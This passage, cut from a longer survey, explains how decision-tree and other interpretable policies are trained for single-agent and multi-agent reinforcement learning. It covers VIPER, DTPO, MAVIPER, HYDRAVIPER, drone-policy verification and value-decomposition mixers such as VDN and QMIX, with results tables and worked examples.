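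Designers can give a tree facts about the past as additional inputs. In the corridor, one yes-or-no input that records the sign would be enough. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, in effect did this for the video game Pong. They gave their trees the ball's velocity and the paddle's velocity and acceleration, which no single screen image shows. Choosing such inputs takes some knowledge of the task. Supplying the raw history takes less knowledge but makes the tree harder to fit and to read. With five steps of 18 inputs, for example, each test in the tree could use any of 90 inputs.

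### Training a tree with gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. This doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree. If a tree tests whether a speed is above 3, moving the cutoff to 3.0001 usually changes no decisions, so the calculated effect is zero. When the cutoff crosses an observed speed, the action for that observation switches abruptly. The choice of which input to test can't be changed gradually either.

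The number of possible trees grows so quickly with depth that checking them all is impractical, as *SPOT* (2025) notes. With 100 candidate tests, there are a million ways to fill the three positions in a full tree of depth two, and $10^{126}$ ways to fill the 63 positions at depth six. CART, a standard algorithm for fitting trees to labelled data, instead adds one test at a time and never revises earlier ones, so its tree can be far from the best.

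Silva and colleagues made trees trainable by softening their tests. A soft, or differentiable, tree replaces each yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \phi)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\beta$ gives each input a weight, $\phi$ is the cutoff, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the answer changes near the cutoff. At each test, the tree follows both branches, giving weight $\mu$ to "yes" and $1 - \mu$ to "no". It then uses these weights to average the action probabilities at all its endpoints. The result changes smoothly as the parameters change, so gradient descent can train the tree. But to follow one decision, a person would have to calculate a weighted sum at every test and then combine the probabilities from every endpoint.

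After training, Silva and colleagues therefore converted the soft tree into an ordinary one. At each test, they kept only the input with the largest weight, rescaled the cutoff to match and restored the yes-or-no answer. At each endpoint, they kept only the most probable action.

Hardening can discard much of what the tree has learned. In the example with $x$ and $y$, suppose a soft test has weights of 1 and −0.9 and a cutoff of zero, so it favours "yes" when $x$ is greater than $0.9y$. It favours the wrong action on only 5% of the square. Hardening drops $y$ and leaves the test $x > 0$, which is true everywhere and so gives the wrong action on half the square.

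Silva and colleagues measured this loss on four tasks. In cart pole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft. In the wildfire task, two drones should stay close to two spreading fires. In the StarCraft task, three units search for enemies and fight them.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
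| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the networks on every task, so the poor result on Lunar Lander arose during hardening. On the wildfire task, the hardened tree beat the network by a wide margin. It checks only distances to the north and west, which suits a simulation where fires always spread from southeast to northwest, so it would probably do badly if the wind changed.

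The learning method matters even for a tree with one test. Silva and colleagues looked for cutoffs at which training would stop making changes in a problem with four states. They found five for Q-learning, which trains a model to predict the return from each action, and only one of these was optimal. They found one for policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly, and it was very close to the optimum.

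Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoided hardening, the conversion of a soft tree's tests to yes-or-no tests after training. Their method, SYMPOL, always chooses actions with yes-or-no tests, so people can read exactly the tree that was trained. To calculate gradients, it ignores the rounding of each answer to yes or no and uses the smooth function underneath. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing an arm upright and hold it there, a soft tree scored an average of −310 before hardening and −1,343 afterwards. SYMPOL averaged −323, and a neural network −191.

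SYMPOL trains a decision tree with approximate gradients, and this kind of training can be unstable. A change to the test at the top of the tree sends observations down different paths and can alter the whole policy. Marton and colleagues reduced the instability by basing each update on more experience as training went on.

### How small mistakes build up in imitation

Another way around the gradient problem is to train a network as an expert and fit a tree, the student, to its choices. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a program records what the expert observes and does and treats the record as labelled examples. The examples cover only the situations the expert gets into. A good expert in cart pole keeps the pole nearly upright, so the record has few examples of how to rescue a tipping pole. A student that makes a small mistake ends up in one of these rarely recorded states, where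 it is more likely to make another.

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the damage. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the expert in an average share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. The probability that the student has left the expert's path by any given step is at most $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case it earns nothing from then on, while the expert would have earned 1 at every step. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

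$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_S) \le \varepsilon T^2$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_S$ the student's. For example, suppose the student makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps and loses all later reward when it does. It loses about 4.9 points on average in an episode of 100 steps and about 18.8 in one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If each mistake cost only one point, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

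DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects examples from the student's mistakes. The first round works like behaviour cloning. The program then runs the student, records the states it reaches and looks up what the expert would do in each one. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new student. The data now include states in which the pole is tipping, along with the expert's corrections.

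Bastani and colleagues restate the guarantee for DAgger, which in terms of return is

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_S) \le uT\varepsilon_N + C$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the training error of the best permitted policy on the states that the students visited over $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert acts from then on, and $C$ is a remainder that hardly grows with $T$. If the expert can always recover from a mistake with a fixed loss of performance, the limit grows in proportion to $T$. But if one mistake can end the episode, as when the pole falls, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the limit grows with $T^2$ again.

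The guarantee also requires enough rounds and a training method with certain properties. Bastani and colleagues point out that no method for training trees has these properties, so the guarantee does not cover DAgger with trees. DAgger is still a sensible procedure, and in practice Kohler and colleagues found that it produced clearly better policies than behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

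DAgger can't help if no permitted tree comes close to the expert, because $\varepsilon_N$ then stays large. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) raises this objection to methods that approximate an expert with a tree.

### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad, which wastes a small tree's few tests on decisions that hardly matter. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER to concentrate on the important ones. It repeats the following steps:

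1. Run the current student for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round, the expert acts instead.
2. Label each state with the expert's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state $s$ the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it with CART.

After the last round, VIPER compares all the trees and keeps the one that performs best.

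In the weight, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert acts afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the expected return if the expert acts from the start. The weight is $V(s)$ minus the lowest $Q(s,a)$, or how much expected return the agent loses by taking the worst action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the three possible moves lead to expected returns of 10, 10 and 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the returns might be 10, 4 and 2, which gives a weight of 8. VIPER draws the second state 80 times as often, so a mistake there adds more to CART's training error.

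Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with an invented corridor that has its largest prize down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The expert goes left and turns into the passage. A student that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turning, but it misses the passage and gets nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, yet collects nearly as much. The student that goes left therefore scores better if we count disagreements, but the student that goes right scores better if we weight each disagreement by the reward it loses.

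VIPER's weights are still crude, because they depend on the worst action even when the tree would never choose it. Some experts provide only action probabilities, without estimates of return, so VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead. These reflect how strongly the expert prefers an action, which may not match how much a mistake would reduce the return.

On Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and endpoints) that scored a perfect 21, the same as the expert. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a version of cart pole, a tree with one test and two endpoints got a perfect score. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

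Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted decision trees that software could verify, which is possible even for trees far too large for a person to follow. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network handled that position correctly. After the researchers added one test at the top of the tree, the software proved that the tree never loses.

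*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Other researchers shrink such trees afterwards, for example by removing branches (*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, 2026). Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to teams of agents.

A more recent experiment shows that a student with higher fidelity can get a much lower return. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted several simple models to experts' choices, using only states that the experts had visited. In one comparison on Lunar Lander, a decision tree agreed with the expert in 78.0% of states but kept only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in 73.0% of states but collected 198.4% of the expert's return, which suggests that the expert was weak.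 With a different expert on the same task, the tree kept 81.8% of the return and logistic regression kept 99.1%.

### Training a tree without an expert

An expert may use a strategy that suits a network but not a tree. Suppose an expert in a version of the landmark task always moves along whichever axis has the larger remaining distance. To copy it, a tree must check whether $x$ is greater than $y$, which a small tree does badly. A tree that first moves all the way right and then all the way up takes the same number of steps. Direct training can find this simpler route, while imitation pushes the tree towards the expert's strategy.

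*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) proposes a direct method called DTPO. It starts with a tree that has a single endpoint and gives every action the same probability. In each round, the agent acts for 10,000 steps, and the program estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. It uses these estimates to calculate how the action probabilities should change at each observation, and a standard algorithm fits a new tree to the changed probabilities. The gradient is calculated only for the tree's outputs, so it never has to pass through the tree's tests. DTPO keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree it has found, keeping only the most probable action at each endpoint.

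Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks and limited every tree to 16 endpoints. They also trained two kinds of network: a deep Q-network (DQN), which VIPER used as its expert, and one trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method that inspired DTPO. These are some of the average returns:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 367.1 | 493.8 | 305.6 | 492.6 |
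| Cart pole, starting with the pole down | 444.0 | 413.6 | 599.1 | 517.1 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −207.5 | −628.5 | −153.8 | −149.3 |
| Icy 12 × 12 grid with holes | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Risky three-dimensional grid | 0.00 | 49.3 | 0.00 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Neither VIPER nor DTPO is better in general. VIPER depends on the expert it copies, and on the risky grid that expert, a DQN, learned nothing useful. DTPO came close to the PPO network there, but it did badly on the icy grid, where the PPO network also failed.

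Across the 17 tasks, the better tree beat the better network on four, tied on two and came within 5% on another five. The trees lost most clearly on tic-tac-toe and on tasks that involve swinging a pole or arm. These results come from only three training runs per method, and some varied widely. VIPER's average on cart pole, for instance, has a standard error of 121.

Vos and Verwer also varied the size of the trees and kept the best of six runs. Four endpoints were enough for nearly the best return on cart pole, and 16 on Pendulum. When the pole was hanging down at the start, the trees needed between 64 and 128 endpoints.

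### Which tasks trees can handle

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They distilled existing expert networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 simpler policies: ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and very small networks. To compare policies of different forms, they rewrote each one as a Python program with every calculation spelled out. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the memory its text took up as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

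The simpler policies almost always matched their experts on classic control tasks such as cart pole. On average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, although some fairly simple policies solved HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, and Pong, which has 20 in the version tested. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

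Kohler and colleagues lowered the score required to solve some robot tasks, so a policy that solved one of them may not have matched the best network. Because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, their failure on Seaquest is weak evidence that no readable policy exists for that game.

Trees do best when each input has only a few possible values, because they can answer a question like "is there lava in the next square?" with one test instead of approximating a smooth function with many steps. On one grid task with lava, SYMPOL's tree averaged 0.953 and Marton and colleagues' network averaged 0.760. On another, both did well, but reading the tree revealed a fault. The tree made the agent follow the wall and avoid lava, but it had no test for the goal, which was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did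 agents with black-box policies. The researchers then retrained a tree with random positions, and it solved the task.

Trees have more difficulty with physical control, though the published gaps can exaggerate this. On Pendulum, Marton and colleagues distilled a network into trees of depth eight, which scored −854 on average. Vos and Verwer's VIPER trees averaged about −207 with at most 16 leaves. Their version of Pendulum allowed only full force to the left or right, but the usual version also allows both actions. If the set-ups otherwise match, a small tree could have scored about −207 in Marton and colleagues' experiment too. Most of the loss there would then come from how they obtained the trees, since an expert that chooses between two actions is easier to copy than one that can apply any amount of force.

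The evidence that a policy's form limits its performance is stronger on Lunar Lander. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, the neural network averaged a return of 241 and SYMPOL's tree averaged −57. Kohler and colleagues found that a small network offered the best balance of return and simplicity. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression kept more of the expert's return than trees did for two of three experts. Landing depends on position, speed and angle together, and a weighted sum can combine these inputs, while a test on a single input can't. But Marton and colleagues' soft trees, which can also combine inputs, averaged −124, while Silva and colleagues' soft trees reached 97.9, so training must account for part of the difference.

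Good results on video games depend on where the inputs come from. Kohler and colleagues gave their policies the positions of objects on the screen, which people can understand. Qian and colleagues' trees roughly matched two of their experts on Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, but the trees received 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the images. One of the tests is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and a person can follow the tree to its action without learning what that feature measures.

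## What changes when a whole team must be interpretable

The experiments in the last section replaced one network with one simpler policy. If a designer replaces only one team member's network with a decision tree, that tree acts alongside expert networks that behave as before. But if the designer replaces every network, each tree acts alongside other trees, and trees that work well with experts may work badly together.

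### How mismatches combine

Suppose each tree chooses the same action as its expert 95% of the time, and the trees' mismatches are independent. Then all three trees in the landmark task match their experts in $0.95^3$, or 86%, of steps, and a team of seven would do so in 70%. If mismatches are also independent from step to step, a single tree matches its expert throughout a 25-step episode 28% of the time, and a team of three does so 2% of the time.

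Real mismatches may not be independent. The whole team would match its experts 95% of the time if all seven trees departed from them at the same steps, but only 65% of the time if no two trees ever departed at the same step.

How much a tree's mismatch with its expert lowers the reward, if at all, depends on what the agent's teammates do at the same time. If two agents swap landmarks, both trees disagree with their experts, but the team still covers every landmark. If only one of them heads for the other's landmark, the two may collide and leave a landmark uncovered.

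Teammates' mistakes can also put an agent in unfamiliar situations. An expert teammate might always avoid the landmark on the left, so a tree trained beside it never encounters a teammate there. Once another tree replaces the expert, it may go there often. Behaviour cloning has a similar weakness even with a single agent, whose own mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar states.

### IVIPER: one tree at a time

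Milani and colleagues developed two ways of training a team of decision trees. The simpler one, IVIPER, applies VIPER to each agent separately and treats the other agents' expert networks as part of the environment. IVIPER collects data while the agent's current tree acts beside these experts, and it calculates each state's weight as if the other agents act as experts. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best beside the experts.

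These weights can miss states that matter to the team. Suppose two agents guard a door, each can stay or leave, and the team gets a reward of 10 if at least one stays. The experts both stay. If one agent leaves, the other still guards the door, so even the worst action doesn't lower the reward, and both agents' data give this state a weight of zero. Neither tree learns to stay, so both agents may leave.

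Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER when only one agent has to be interpretable or when the agents don't need to coordinate. They expect IVIPER to do worst with shallow trees, which are the easiest for people to read.

### MAVIPER: trees grown together

The second method, MAVIPER, trains all the trees jointly. It collects data by running the whole team of current trees, so the recorded states include those that follow from other trees' mistakes. To weight a state for agent $i$, it averages over the actions that the other agents might take:

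$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[ Q_i(x, a_i^*, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i}) \right]$$

Here $x$ describes the whole situation, $a_i^*$ is the expert's action and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. In the door example, the loss from leaving is 0 if the teammate stays and 10 if the teammate leaves, so the state has a weight of 5.

MAVIPER then grows the trees one level at a time, taking the agents in turn. Before adding a level to a tree, it fits temporary trees to predict what every agent's finished tree will do in each recorded state. If too few of the predicted actions match the experts', MAVIPER removes the state from the data for that tree. With three agents, at least two have to match. Milani and colleagues reason that one agent's correct action helps little if its teammates get theirs wrong, so a small tree should use its few tests on other states.

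After the last round, MAVIPER keeps the set of trees that performs best as a team, while IVIPER chooses its trees without testing them together.

A team may still reach the states that MAVIPER filters out of the training data, and its trees then have fewer examples of how to respond.

### Replacing one agent and replacing the team

Milani and colleagues measured both kinds of replacement. The individual performance ratio compares a team in which one agent uses a tree with a team made up entirely of experts. The joint performance ratio does the same for a team in which every member uses a tree:

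$$\text{individual} = \frac{U(\hat{\pi}_i, \pi^*_{-i})}{U(\pi^*)}, \qquad \text{joint} = \frac{U(\hat{\pi}_Z, \pi^*_{-Z})}{U(\pi^*)}$$

Here $U$ is the team's performance, $\hat{\pi}$ stands for trees and $\pi^*$ for experts, and $Z$ is the set of agents in the team. Any opponents keep their expert policies. A ratio of 1 means the trees do as well as the experts. The ratio can exceed 1 because it compares performance rather than how closely the trees copy the experts.

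The experiments used the landmark task and two others. In physical deception, two defenders know which of two targets is real, but an adversary doesn't. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real one. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey.

At depth six, a team with a single MAVIPER tree kept more than 75% of the experts' performance in every task. The same was true of IVIPER, except for the adversary in physical deception. At depth two, only MAVIPER produced a predator that performed close to the expert, but at depths four and six the two methods' predators were about equally good. On the landmark task, single trees from the two methods performed similarly.

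Larger differences appeared when whole teams used trees. MAVIPER's teams beat IVIPER's at depths two, four and six, on the landmark task and as defenders in physical deception. At depths four and six, IVIPER's landmark teams did no better than trees fitted to a record of the experts' behaviour. In predator-prey, MAVIPER had a clear advantage only for prey at depth two and predators at depth four.

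The defenders' results with trees of depth four show how much coordination can matter. Against a neural-network adversary, the expert defenders succeeded in 90% of episodes, MAVIPER's trees in 76% and IVIPER's in 32%, so the joint performance ratios are about 0.84 for MAVIPER and 0.36 for IVIPER. The adversary reached the real target in 62% of episodes against the experts, 71% against MAVIPER's trees and 77% against IVIPER's.

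To find out why, Milani and colleagues measured how much each depth-four tree relied on each input. One MAVIPER defender relied mostly on the position of one target, and its teammate on the position of the other. Both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target, which is sensible for an agent with an expert teammate. But because both did so, they were less likely to cover the decoy, and their movements could give away which target was real.

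MAVIPER's advantage depends partly on how performance is measured. When Milani and colleagues scored the depth-six defenders by reward, MAVIPER, IVIPER and plain imitation were about equal. The defenders' reward also depends on how well the adversary plays, so a weak team can score well against a weak opponent. On the landmark task, MAVIPER's teams also earned higher rewards.

### HYDRAVIPER: separate trees, shared data

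MAVIPER's joint training is slow. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, propose a method called HYDRAVIPER, which fits each tree separately but chooses the training data for the team as a whole. It weights a state by comparing the experts' joint action with the worst joint action that the team could take:

$$w(\mathbf{o}) = \bar{V}(\mathbf{o}) - \min_{\mathbf{a}} \bar{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a})$$

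Here $\mathbf{o}$ contains all the agents' observations, $\mathbf{a}$ is a joint action, and the bars denote an average over the team's members. In the door example, the worst joint action is for both agents to leave, so the state that IVIPER would ignore has a weight of 10.

HYDRAVIPER draws one sample according to these weights and fits every agent's tree to it, giving each tree only its own agent's observations. Sharing a sample can help the trees make compatible choices. For example, suppose small trees can't tell 100 recorded states apart. In 52 of them, the first expert goes left and the second goes right, and in the other 48 they do the reverse. Trees fitted to all 100 states follow the majority, so the first agent always goes left, the second always goes right, and they never collide. If each tree had its own random sample, "left" could be the majority choice in both, and the agents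 would head for the same place.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, which studies teams of neural networks that learn from a centralised teacher. If the teacher switches between two good joint patterns for reasons that an individual agent can't observe, a student trained to minimise its average error may choose an action halfway between them. Even with a better teacher, agents that act independently can't in general reproduce both patterns without mixing actions from the two. A tree with one action at each endpoint avoids the halfway action but gives up one of the patterns, which doesn't reduce performance if the other is equally good.

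HYDRAVIPER saves time both when it collects data and when it chooses the final trees. A state where the team's joint action makes no difference has a weight of zero in every round, because the weights depend only on the experts. HYDRAVIPER counts these states and runs the latest trees for enough episodes to replace them, until it has used up a fixed budget. To choose among the sets of trees from all the rounds, it tests each set briefly and then uses most of the remaining test episodes on the promising ones.

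Calculating the weights requires a search through the team's joint actions, which takes a lot of computation in large teams. A traffic simulation with seven intersections had 1,944 joint actions. Chen and colleagues divided the intersections into two neighbouring groups, each with at most 72 joint actions. In a test with a small budget, this reduced the running time by 20% and kept traffic queues about as short as before.

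### Results against the experts

Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on the landmark task, physical deception and two traffic simulations based on real roads in Germany. Each agent in the traffic simulations controls the lights at one intersection. The Cologne road has three intersections and the Ingolstadt road has seven. Each tree had a maximum depth of four, which allows up to 15 tests. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, and the table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

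| Task and measure | Experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark task, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 ± 1.7 | 160.9 ± 4.3 | 144.4 ± 2.1 | 144.5 ± 2.7 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.2 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.5 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 ± 2.5 | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 16.7 ± 1.5 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 ± 1.1 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 19.8 ± 1.5 |

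HYDRAVIPER was also the fastest method on every task. These are the average running times in minutes:

| Task | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark task | 41 | 353 | 3 |
| Physical deception | 34 | 196 | 20 |
| Cologne | 564 | 625 | 228 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,262 | 872 | 187 |

On the landmark task, HYDRAVIPER's penalty was about 18% higher than the experts', and IVIPER's was 31% higher. Coordinated training therefore removed about 43% of the gap between IVIPER's trees and the experts without increasing the maximum depth, so that part of the loss came from the training method, not from the depth limit. HYDRAVIPER did worse on this task when Chen and colleagues gave it the weights from IVIPER, which supports the same explanation.

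Training may also account for some of the remaining 18%. A looser depth limit can't make the best possible team worse, yet HYDRAVIPER's trees of depth five did slightly worse than those of depth four in all four tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that their small training budget in this test provided too little data for the larger trees. Trees of depth two and three also did worse on the landmark task, according to the researchers because such shallow trees can't take account of both the landmarks and the other agents.

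The trees did better in traffic. In Cologne, HYDRAVIPER's average queue was 12% shorter than the experts', but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. In Ingolstadt it was 14% shorter, and the intervals don't overlap. The training method also mattered. Trees fitted only to a record of the experts' behaviour produced an average queue of 169 in Ingolstadt, more than seven times as long as the experts'.

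These results only partly support the earlier finding that MAVIPER is better than IVIPER, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats without restricting it to particular tasks. MAVIPER did better on the landmark task again, but its average queues were longer than IVIPER's in both cities, though the intervals overlapped. Chen and colleagues say that MAVIPER failed to coordinate the intersections but don't identify the cause. Its filter may have removed too much data. If each of seven trees independently matched its expert 80% of the time, a rule requiring at least six matches would discard about 42% of the recorded states.

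The comparison is not an independent replication, because three of the five researchers behind HYDRAVIPER had also worked on MAVIPER. The teams of agents are also small. Chen and colleagues believed that seven was the largest number of coordinated agents in any study of this kind. By comparison, other researchers have used neural networks to control 2,510 traffic lights in a simulation.

### When trees beat their experts

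Requiring small, interpretable trees may still have lengthened queues in Ingolstadt, even though the trees beat their experts. Chen and colleagues had trained those experts for 500 episodes, and better controllers may exist. The shortest achievable average queue is unknown, but if it were 15, the requirement could account for up to 4.8 of the trees' 19.8.

Trees can outperform the networks that supplied all their training labels. One reason is that HYDRAVIPER runs for 100 rounds and keeps the set of trees with the best results, so it selects for short queues rather than agreement with the networks. A small tree may also leave out a network's mistakes. If a network sometimes changes the lights for no good reason, a tree with 16 endpoints is probably too small to reproduce those changes.

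For a city that had to choose between these two controllers, the trees would be the better choice, however much performance was lost by making them interpretable. But the result doesn't show that trees would still outperform a neural network with more training, or that they would still win on a larger road network.

### Larger trees for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted bigger decision trees to neural networks that controlled simulated drones. The drones exchanged messages and had 200 steps to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees matched the networks' actions 98.2% of the time with three drones, 97.9% with five and 96.8% with seven. If each drone's mismatches were independent of the others', all seven drones would match at about 80% of steps.

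In the five-drone team, 68% of the mismatches happened when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% happened when another drone was within two squares. The mismatches therefore had little effect on safety. Drones using the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, and a mathematical model of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%. The effect on teamwork was larger, with all three targets captured in 48.2% of episodes using the networks, compared with 43.8% in the model of the trees.

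Farooq and Iqbal achieved this fidelity with trees that few people could read. At depth 15, each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests. When they limited the depth to ten, fidelity fell to 91.2%. If mismatches are independent, all five drones would then match at about 63% of steps instead of 90%. The higher figures also required inputs that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that received only the drones' 14 raw observations reached 78.2%.

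### Reading a team of trees

None of these studies asked people whether they could understand the agents. Milani and colleagues relied on the common view that small trees are interpretable. Chen and colleagues evaluated their agents by performance and running time, which they treated as stand-ins for practical usefulness. Farooq and Iqbal say their full trees are for software to verify, and suggest that human auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions.

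A person can read every agent's decision tree and still not foresee what the team will do. A tree of depth four has at most 16 endpoints, but seven such trees have up to $16^7$, or about 268 million, combinations of endpoints. Many of these never occur, but to find out which ones do, the reader has to work out how each agent's actions change what the other agents observe.

Suppose a decision tree at each intersection on a main road turns the light green when more than five vehicles are waiting. One green light releases a group of vehicles, which reach the next intersection together and trigger a green light there too. Traffic may then flow smoothly along the road. But if the next stretch of road is short, the vehicles may fill it and block the intersection behind them. Neither outcome is written in any of the trees, and which one occurs depends on the length of the road and the speed of the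 traffic.

Farooq and Iqbal found a case of behaviour that isn't written in the trees. They wanted a probability of at least 75% that drones would take different roles, with some much closer to a target than others, but the probability was 68.8%. The trees had no input for a drone's role, and the relevant decisions depended mostly on the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. Any division of labour therefore came from the drones' positions.

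They calculated this probability with a model checker, software that works out how likely an outcome is from a formal description of the agents and their environment. The number of possible situations grows so quickly with team size that they checked for collisions one pair of drones at a time and added up the probabilities. They estimated the behaviour of the other drones from simulations, so the results are not strict guarantees. The checks took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. The checks assume that the drones start at random positions, so a team released from one corner of the grid would need a new check.

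## Interpretable accounts of each agent's contribution

A person who can read every agent's policy may still not know which agents earned the team's reward. Value decomposition methods address this credit assignment problem during training by combining a separate score for each agent into an estimate of the value of what the whole team does. If people can read how the scores combine, they can also read how much credit each agent gets. But a combination simple enough to read may describe the team's reward badly, and the agents may then learn to make worse choices.

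### How value decomposition works

Each agent $i$ has a model that calculates a score $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ for every action $a_i$, where $\tau_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. Another component, the mixer, combines the agents' scores into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the team's return. The training program compares this estimate with the team's rewards and adjusts the mixer and the agents' models together. The agents receive no individual rewards. After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest score, without using the mixer.

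This works only if the agents' separate best choices also form the best joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = \left( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\tau_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(\tau_N, a_N) \right)$$

Three agents with five actions each can then find the best joint action by comparing 15 scores instead of 125 joint values.

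The simplest mixer, VDN (value-decomposition networks), adds up the scores, so $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i$. The sum is largest when every agent picks its highest-scoring action, so VDN always satisfies IGM. QMIX uses a neural network as its mixer and requires it to be monotonic, meaning that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when an agent's score rises, which also satisfies IGM. The network's weights depend on the full state, so the same scores can combine differently in different situations. This makes it hard for a person to tell how much each agent contributed.

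VDN's sum is easy to read, but an agent with a score of 7 hasn't necessarily contributed more than one with a score of 2. Adding 5 to all of one agent's scores and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves every total unchanged, so training doesn't favor either version. Only the differences between scores for the same agent's actions have a clear meaning.

Even these differences can mislead when agents duplicate each other's work. In the earlier example of two guards, the team gets 10 if at least one of them stays at the door. If the training data cover all four combinations equally, the best-fitting sum assigns each guard 5 for staying, although staying adds nothing if the other guard stays and 10 if the other leaves. Both guards still learn to stay, so the inaccurate account doesn't reduce performance here.

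### A game that a sum gets wrong

Son and colleagues constructed a small game in which two agents each choose A, B or C once. They get 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained each method on 20,000 steps of random choices, so all nine combinations came up about equally often.

An agent that chooses A gets 8 a third of the time and −12 the rest of the time, an average of −5.3. Choosing B or C gives an average of −4, and the average over all nine combinations is −4.4. The sum with the smallest squared error values a combination by adding the averages for the two agents' choices and subtracting the overall average. This gives $-5.3 - 5.3 + 4.4 = -6.2$ if both choose A and $-4 - 4 + 4.4 = -3.6$ if both choose B. Each agent therefore avoids A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8. The values that Son and colleagues obtained for VDN are close to this calculation:

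| Choices | True payoff | Best-fitting sum | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 8 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −8.1 |
| First agent A, second agent B | −12 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −8.1 |
| Both B | 0 | −3.6 | −3.5 | 0.0 |

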